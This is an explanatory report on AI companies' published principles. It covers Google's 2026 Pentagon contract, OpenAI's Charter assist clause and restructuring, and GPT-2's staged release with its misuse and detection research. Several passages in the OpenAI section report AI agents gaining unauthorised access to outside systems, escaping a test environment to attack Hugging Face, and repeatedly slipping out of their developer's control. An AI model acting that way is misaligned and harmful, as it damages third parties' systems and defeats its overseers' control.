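Microsoft set out six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. IBM's principles of the same year were that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and the insights drawn from it belong to their creator, and that AI systems should be transparent and explainable. Unlike Google, which later withdrew its promise, neither company listed applications it would refuse to build.

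By the end of the decade there were so many documents of this kind that researchers began to survey them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, searched for guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and coded each for the values it invoked. Five principles each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all of them. The documents also differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice.

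*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared a smaller set of prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight themes. Five roughly matched those in the earlier survey, and the others included human control of technology and the professional responsibility of the people who build it. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight, which suggests that their writers were converging, though it is less clear on what. For example, two companies can both promise fairness while one means equal error rates for every group and the other means ignoring group membership, and those definitions can require different systems.

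### Do principles change what people do?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports one of the few experiments on whether people follow published principles. The ACM, the largest professional society for computing, had just updated its code. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven short scenarios, each of which ended in an ethical decision. Showing some participants the code and telling them to consider it had no observable effect on their answers, compared with those of a control group.

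This is decent evidence that handing people a code does little by itself. It doesn't settle whether company principles work, because the participants answered questions about hypothetical cases and no manager, reviewer or customer would hold them to the code. If principles have an effect, it probably comes through procedures such as the internal review committees that some large companies set up.

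Critics suspected that the principles were never meant to have much effect. They accused companies of "ethics washing", or adopting ethical language to improve their image or persuade lawmakers that regulation was unnecessary. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argued that companies were turning to ethics as an easier option than binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, also made the accusation of ethics washing in 2019. He had worked on the group's "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to Metzinger, the group, in which industry was heavily represented, softened these into "critical concerns".

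Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, because many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which have some influence on how doctors behave. He argued that AI developers, even those with good motives, lack several supports that doctors have. Doctors and patients share an aim, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's health first, whereas developers also have to serve shareholders and customers. Doctors can draw on their profession's long history to judge what good conduct looks like in a particular case. Their profession also puts principles into practice through tested methods such as ethics committees, training and review. A professional body can bar a doctor who betrays a patient from practising, but no comparable body can stop someone from developing AI. Mittelstadt thought that without these supports,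 agreement on principles might only hide disagreement about what to do.

Even if most of this is true, the principles may still have been worth having, because a published promise gives employees, journalists and campaigners a text to hold the company to. They can cite it if the company breaks the promise and ask for an explanation if the company deletes it. Google's experience after 2025 is the best available test of this argument.

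### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work and for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google confirmed amending its existing contract. The contract reportedly states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts told Nolan that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, and The Jerusalem Post quoted a clause giving Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

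Google probably could not have signed this contract under its 2018 list. To keep a promise not to supply AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, the company would have needed some influence over, or at least some knowledge of, how the Pentagon used its models. The 2025 principles require Google to weigh benefits against risks, which it can claim to have done for almost any contract. In October 2026 a spokesperson was still telling the BBC that Google reviews such contracts for compliance with its AI principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report.

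Employees did use the old texts against the company. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a former research scientist there, describes his campaign of several months to prevent the deal. He is plainly a partisan witness, but he documents much of what he did. He asked colleagues in an internal discussion channel how they could get Google to keep to its AI principles, organised a petition to Jeff Dean with about 250 signatures, and wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that Google could have proposed to the Pentagon. He reasoned that Dean, by signing the weapons pledge, had in effect agreed to leave if Google made such a deal. When Hassabis told staff that the company's principles hadn't changed, Turner pointed to prohibitions that were no longer in them. He argued that a principle has to be settled before a hard case arrives, or people will find reasons to set it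 aside when the benefits look large.

None of this stopped the contract. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that more than 560 employees had signed an open letter against it by the day Google signed the deal. The number later rose to around a thousand. DeepMind's British staff then began trying to form a union, as Nolan (2026) reported in May. Resignations continued into the autumn. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids and left in October over its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

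The 2018 protest succeeded without a list to cite, because the list was one of its results. That suggests the text mattered less than the employees' bargaining power, which had shrunk by 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. Google's situation had also changed. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Keeping a strict rule was now harder than it had been for any company in 2018, because a developer could expect both to lose business to its rivals and to be punished by its government.

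The charge of ethics washing therefore fits Google's principles badly for their first years but rather well after 2025. While the list existed, it gave the company a reason to stay away from some military work. In March 2026, after the list was gone, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Mittelstadt's argument holds up better, because Google wrote the promise, interpreted it and deleted it, and nobody outside the company had the standing to object at any stage. The defence of principles is about half right. The published text made the reversal easy to see and gave critics precise words to quote, but it gave them no way to prevent the reversal.

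Google couldn't rewrite the weapons pledge, because the Future of Life Institute keeps the text. Turner thought that anyone who had signed it should explain how staying at Google was consistent with it, say openly that they no longer held to it, or leave. Dean had left by August 2026, but he did not publicly indicate that the contract was the reason.

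## What does the OpenAI Charter promise, and has the promise been tested?

The OpenAI Charter is a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, two months before Google published its own. Much of it is as general as other companies' principles, but in the assist clause OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to build AGI first, and to help that rival instead. Google only ruled out certain products, while OpenAI offered to give up its own attempt at the technology it existed to develop. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions, and it worded them so loosely that it may never have to.

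### The four principles

The OpenAI Charter begins with the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this outcome. Without that addition, the clause about assisting another project would make little sense, because OpenAI would fail its mission if someone else built AGI first.

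OpenAI has not always used this wording. According to Gioino, its tax filings for 2021 to 2023 described the mission as building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and its 2024 filing returned to the Charter's version. Critics mainly noticed that the 2024 filing dropped the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University argued that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. His complaint is fair, but the same edit also replaced "build" with "ensure", which fits much better with letting a rival finish first.

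The Charter follows its mission statement with four principles. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or concentrate power unduly. It also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". (A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must legally put another party's interests first.) Under "long-term safety", it promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. This principle also contains the assist clause.

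Under "technical leadership", OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The last principle, "cooperative orientation", committed it to working with other institutions and providing public goods, which in 2018 meant publishing most of its research. OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons, and it began doing so within a year, with GPT-2.

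The commitment to technical leadership is in tension with the assist clause. OpenAI promised to stay at the front, and to step back only if it failed and a suitable competitor got ahead. The clause requires nothing of OpenAI while it leads, and OpenAI made no specific promise about what it would do if others were close behind.

### What would have to happen

In its Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

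"Value-aligned" is the least clear of these terms. It could mean that a project's leaders share OpenAI's values, that they want AGI to benefit everyone, or that they know how to build a system with good values. A government laboratory that takes every technical precaution but wants AGI mainly for its own country might be value-aligned only in the third sense.

"Safety-conscious" is a little better, but it describes an attitude, and a project that cares about safety can still be bad at it. OpenAI didn't name any practice that would count as evidence, such as outside testing, well-secured weights or a record of delaying releases.

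Whoever decides whether a project is close to AGI has to apply the Charter's definition, under which AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. "Most" could refer to wages, hours or occupations, and much valuable work is physical. They then have to estimate the project's chance of success, and two competent forecasters could easily give the same company a 40% and a 60% chance.

The meaning of "success" is also unclear. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of building AGI within two years, and a 60% chance that any AGI it built would be safe. The project meets the suggested trigger if success means building AGI, but falls short if success means building it safely, because the chance of that is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. OpenAI could then go on competing with a project that probably needs its help.

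The trigger has a further weakness in a crowded field. Suppose three rivals each have a 30% chance of building AGI within two years, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66.$$

Somebody will probably build AGI in that time, but no single rival has a 50% chance of doing so, so the suggested trigger would leave OpenAI free to compete with all three. In the 2013 model of a race between teams, developers take the fewest precautions when the contest is close, as it is here.

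Even if a rival clearly qualified, OpenAI could not carry out the promise without the rival's consent. The rival might not want to give a competitor's staff access to its weights, and competition law might not allow two large companies to agree that one will stop competing. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over researchers and computing power. OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a project qualifies and gave employees and outsiders no procedure for arguing that one does.

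The clause contains some of the five parts that ARC Evals proposed in 2023. It has a limit, although the limit concerns a rival's abilities rather than OpenAI's own, and a response more drastic than a pause. But it provides for no evaluation of whether anyone has reached the limit, and no accountability if OpenAI ignores the result.

### Would Anthropic qualify?

Anthropic is the obvious rival to test the conditions on in 2026. Its legal purpose, according to Lévesque (2026) in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This is close to OpenAI's mission, so Anthropic looks value-aligned on paper. But Lévesque compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three favour money when it conflicts with the mission. If that is right, none of them is value-aligned in any sense that matters, and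 the clause could hardly apply to any leading company.

Recent evidence suggests that Anthropic is safety-conscious. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

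On the other side, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, points out that Anthropic's models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, as have Meta's and OpenAI's. The coalition considered OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an incident like this disqualifies a project, OpenAI would not meet its own standard.

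Whether Anthropic is close enough to AGI depends partly on how close OpenAI is. Not For Private Gain reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a strong rival could well have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But the clause applies only to a project that gets close before OpenAI does, and on Altman's forecast OpenAI may well be first.

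There is no agreed measure of who is ahead. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure for the industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This would make models easier to compare, but perplexity doesn't measure economically valuable work, and GPT-4 had already shown that better prediction doesn't lead predictably to particular abilities. Delays also complicate the comparison, because each week that Anthropic waits is evidence that it is safety-conscious but makes it less likely to be first.

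Reasonable people could therefore disagree, based on the same facts, about whether Anthropic meets the conditions. OpenAI makes that decision, and it has the most to lose if it decides that Anthropic does.

### The merger talks of November 2023

The closest OpenAI is known to have come to merging with a rival had little to do with these conditions. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Reuters reported that directors had approached Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei declined. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, later testified that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders and that he had opposed it.

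The possible merger with Anthropic did not test the clause, although merging would have been one way to start assisting a competitor. The board was looking for a chief executive in the middle of a crisis, and it made no public finding that Anthropic was close to AGI. The episode is better evidence of the obstacles to using the clause. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. A board that invoked the assist clause against the wishes of staff and investors might be replaced about as quickly.

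### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to move its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no control over the business. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the proposal didn't mention the Charter or the assist clause. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan.

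OpenAI agreed in the fourth clause of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

It is less clear what OpenAI conceded. Not For Private Gain reads the clause as a requirement to adopt the Charter, which would renew the promise to assist a rival. On a narrower reading, the corporation only has to keep the text on its website. The coalition acknowledged that the promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't there.

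The memorandum protects the mission much more firmly than it protects the Charter. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit has to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. No such rule covers edits to the Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" a particular web address, so OpenAI might argue that a revised text at the same address would comply.

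If a rival did come close to AGI, the clause on safety and security issues could matter more. It requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on those issues and disregard shareholders' financial interests. There is a good argument that stepping aside would count as a safety issue, because the Charter presents it as a way to leave time for safety. The directors could consider investors' losses only if they treated it as an ordinary business decision. OpenAI has not publicly explained how widely it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain complained in 2026.

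A merger would face more checks, because the corporation can't sell material assets without the nonprofit's approval, and the attorney general must be notified of a change of control. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the memorandum's first year, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who joined in September 2026.

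The nonprofit also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring was completed, and the nonprofit will receive more shares if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI stopped competing with Anthropic, the nonprofit would probably lose much of this value.

The restructuring also weakened the Charter's promise of broad benefits. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Both arrangements ended, as did the cap on investors' profits.

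The memorandum sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. California sued OpenAI in that court in November 2026, though under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards before the Hugging Face attack, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A similar argument might apply to the Charter if OpenAI kept publishing a promise it had no intention of keeping. The state would first have to show that OpenAI's conduct contradicted the promise, which is difficult when so much of the wording depends on OpenAI's judgement.

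### The principles of 2026

On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause is not among them. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, treated the text as an update of the 2018 Charter and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. This overstated the change, because OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter was still on the company's website in early September, with the assist clause intact.

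The mistake was understandable, because OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles in a public policy agenda that June. The company now uses those principles to explain itself to the public, although it had told California's attorney general that it would carry out its mission using a different set. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't explain what had happened to the assist clause.

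The closest thing to a replacement comes under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI has to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could apply even if no rival were ahead, so it could help in a close race, which the Charter's trigger doesn't cover. But Altman only predicts this cooperation, whereas the Charter made a commitment, and OpenAI would resume its own work afterwards.

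OpenAI's view of competition has changed too. The Charter treated a race late in AGI development as the danger, while Altman's principles begin with the fear that a handful of companies will end up controlling superintelligence. The assist clause could make this more likely by putting two leading developers behind one project. OpenAI also promised in the Charter not to concentrate power unduly, so the conflict was there from the start. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated.

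Altman and Brockman proposed that all developers accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. This is easier to agree to than the assist clause because no company would have to leave the field. But it is just as incomplete because, as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

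### How much is the promise worth?

Supporters can defend the assist clause as a public signal that OpenAI did not want a race, backed by a promise to sacrifice something to avoid one. The promise required little sacrifice in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders and AGI seemed distant to most people. Keeping it now could cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars. Following through would therefore be an impressive signal, but the potential loss also gives everyone a reason to doubt that OpenAI would do it.

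The doubt matters because the clause can reduce racing only if rivals believe it. It is hard to imagine Anthropic delaying a model because it trusted OpenAI to stop competing, and OpenAI doesn't seem to expect rivals to hold back either. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, which it said came at "a real competitive cost", and it now argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

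Not For Private Gain offers a better defence of the clause, which doesn't depend on what rivals believe. The clause makes clear that OpenAI's mission is to see that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, and that this might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. A director who wanted to stop could cite the Charter against colleagues who argued that OpenAI had to win. This benefit is modest, but it could be important if the board were divided.

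Critics are largely right that the clause is too vague to bind OpenAI. The company could refuse to help almost any rival without violating the clause's wording, by disputing the rival's values, caution or lead. Some vagueness was unavoidable in 2018, when nobody knew what a project close to AGI would look like. Eight years later, OpenAI knows much more about its rivals but still has not published a procedure for applying the clause.

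In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out. The coalition wanted the answer in the public report on progress towards the mission, which the memorandum requires at least once a year. OpenAI had not yet published its first report, which was due around the end of October.

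OpenAI could give a useful answer without settling every ambiguity. It could assign the decision to the Safety and Security Committee, which already has the power to halt a release. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. The committee could estimate twice a year how close each rival is to AGI, using a published list of the safety practices it expects, and OpenAI could draft an agreement in advance on what help it would give. OpenAI could still refuse to act, but it would have to go against its own committee's written finding.

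## Why did OpenAI delay GPT-2, and what did the delay show?

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 and released in four steps, starting with the smallest version that day and ending with the largest in November. When OpenAI held the larger versions back, it quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less. The delay gave outside researchers time to study how people might misuse the model. But OpenAI never said what finding would make it keep the largest version private, and two students released a copy of similar size before OpenAI released the original.

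### The fear of misuse

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

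*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, uses interviews with insiders to reconstruct how OpenAI reached this decision. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said staff experimented with the model during 2018 and began to think of it as deepfakes for text. Some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November.

Cameron also gave two reasons that had less to do with GPT-2 itself. First, withholding the model was partly symbolic, because OpenAI wanted researchers to start changing how they published before the stakes were high. Second, OpenAI wanted to set the terms of the discussion before Google published a similar model. Google researchers had mentioned in a January 2019 blog post that a related design might one day generate long, realistic articles, and Cameron expected Google to publish such a model in the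 usual way.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model and explained that each step would leave time to study the effects of the last. The dates and sizes below come from OpenAI's own report on the process, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. (Earlier documents give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

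| 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much smaller model |
| May | 355 million | It was less risky than the full model, and many others could already train one like it |
| August | 774 million | There was little evidence of misuse, and people had found many good uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | It was barely more convincing than the previous model, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse |

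OpenAI released the weights each time, so if a model turned out to be harmful, it could only decline to release the next size.

### Watching for attackers

OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier had little skill and might act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers. Security specialists call these groups advanced persistent threats.

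OpenAI looked for early signs of misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted most of this discussion. It found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

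This is reasonable evidence about the two lower tiers but very weak evidence about the top tier, because a government is unlikely to plan a disinformation campaign on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and considered top-tier groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

OpenAI gave four research partners early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the text, and the University of Oregon studied bias. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research and had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting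 it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. This gave OpenAI some control over criticism of its model, although it did publish findings that made the model look easy to misuse.

### How convincing was the text?

In the first Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. The three largest models each produced 20 versions, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models, the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the result for real New York Times articles.

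Selecting the best stories imitates a propagandist who edits the model's output, but it reveals little about mass-produced text. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without human selection. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

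The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and it equals about 0.06 of a point per question on the original four-point scale. The largest model's best stories did score somewhat higher, with 19 readers giving that model full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

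Many readers noticed errors but excused them because the story as a whole seemed plausible. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but no commenter suggested that a machine had written the story they read. The study used only one news event, and the researchers tested the models one after another, so differences between the groups of readers may have affected the comparison.

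### Could anyone detect it?

OpenAI's simplest detector classified a text by the words and pairs of words it contained. On a test set that was half human-written and half machine-written, where guessing would be 50% accurate, it was 88% accurate against the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% against the largest. OpenAI made a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a separate language model, and this one was about 95% accurate against the largest GPT-2.

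A detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because people write most text online. Suppose a website receives a million posts, GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of them, and the detector is right about 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts are false positives. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, the detector in this example would flag only 990 posts by people.

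Attackers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The results mostly matched the vocabulary and arguments of the source material, though the white supremacist version once produced several lines attacking Christianity. An existing detector missed most of this text. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one network would have been grounds for suspicion.

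### What would have stopped the release?

OpenAI had no threshold for any of these measurements. In May it listed factors it was considering, including how easily people could generate coherent text, how soon others might copy the model, and how much demand there was for good uses, but it gave no weights or limits. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could plausibly change its plan to release the largest model, but it didn't say what kind of finding or how much misuse would do so.

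It is hard to tell how much the evidence influenced OpenAI's decisions. In August, OpenAI wrote that the research on convincing fake text had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released a larger one in the same post. In November, OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest models had made it more inclined to release the last one. By then, the Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, which was close to the misuse OpenAI had feared in February.

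Comparing each model with the previous one also lets a developer justify a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was only slightly more convincing than the 774-million-parameter model, but significantly more convincing than the 355-million-parameter model. A fixed limit would have avoided this problem.

Solaiman and colleagues reported that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been difficult, and that principled ways to make such decisions were urgently needed. Of the five parts that ARC Evals later proposed for a framework, the GPT-2 process included a good deal of evaluation, but OpenAI had not stated a limit or committed to a response in advance.

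### Was GPT-2 the first model a developer withheld for its abilities?

GPT-2 was probably the first well-known language model that a developer publicly withheld because of the risk of misuse, though a company that had quietly withheld a model for the same reason would have left no record. Companies already kept models and data private for commercial reasons, but OpenAI was unusual in citing misuse. According to Shevlane, it was then the only prominent AI laboratory arguing in public that safety might require publishing less.

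Samples of GPT-2's writing had alarmed OpenAI's staff, but by February they had published no test of whether the model could deceive people or make propaganda cheaper. Language models usually improved in small steps, so it was hard to single out one as newly dangerous. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was apparently dangerous because it beat the previous record on a standard prediction test by 0.8.

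The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". OpenAI did not use that phrase in its announcement, where it was much less certain.

### Copies by others

A staged release works only if other people don't publish the same thing first. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He based the estimate on the computing power behind the previous model, and expected a copy to take at least a couple of months.

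Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own version of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His model may not have been as good as he first thought. In an *Addendum*, he admitted that it wasn't identical to OpenAI's and that he had made beginner's mistakes in testing it, such as mixing training data with test data.

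Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, did publish their model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model whose developers had also adopted a staged release, and used computing power that Google provided. Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, as Howard had guessed, and their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most tests. They released the weights in August, days after OpenAI released its 774-million model.

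A model of roughly GPT-2's full size was public after about six months, although OpenAI waited nine months to release its own. By November other groups had also released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release mainly to give the field a full example of one.

Some groups cooperated with the delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size version. But their restraint mattered little once another group released its weights. Shevlane thought the research community was badly suited to this kind of coordination because it was spread over hundreds of organisations and rewarded people for publishing. Training costs soon fell as well. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, noted that by 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

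### The dispute over the decision

Many academics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had shown the full model to a few journalists before the announcement, and one publication told readers in a headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. Shevlane pointed out that a lab can hardly avoid this suspicion, because calling a model newly dangerous also implies that it is a breakthrough. His interviews suggest that OpenAI did want attention for its release decision but was also sincerely worried about misuse.

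The digital rights group EFF criticised how OpenAI had handled the decision, but took no position on whether the company should have released the model. OpenAI had published a short list of possible harms without a rigorous risk assessment, and academics couldn't check the danger because they didn't have the model. EFF also feared that other companies would take OpenAI's decision as permission to stop sharing research. It rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

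These criticisms were fair in February. OpenAI later addressed some of them through the partnerships, but it had agreements with only four institutions, and the best evidence of danger came after OpenAI had made its decision.

Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed defences more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI's results only partly support him. RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, was a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training it required samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published for all four models in May. But anyone studying how attackers might fine-tune the largest model needed its weights.

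Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the delay in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He expected others to copy the model within months but thought the delay would give lawmakers some time to respond. He also wanted researchers to practise such decisions while the consequences were still limited. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made a similar argument in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that people building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating some.

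Howard couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release the model. He thought release would bring malicious use sooner, but that withholding it would leave fewer defences and less public understanding. The attackers he feared most were foreign governments, which could easily afford their own copy. Zelikman conceded this too, and it is probably the biggest weakness in the case for delay. Withholding the weights mainly restrained people who couldn't spend $50,000, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that few of them had serious plans to misuse it.

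### Was the worry misplaced?

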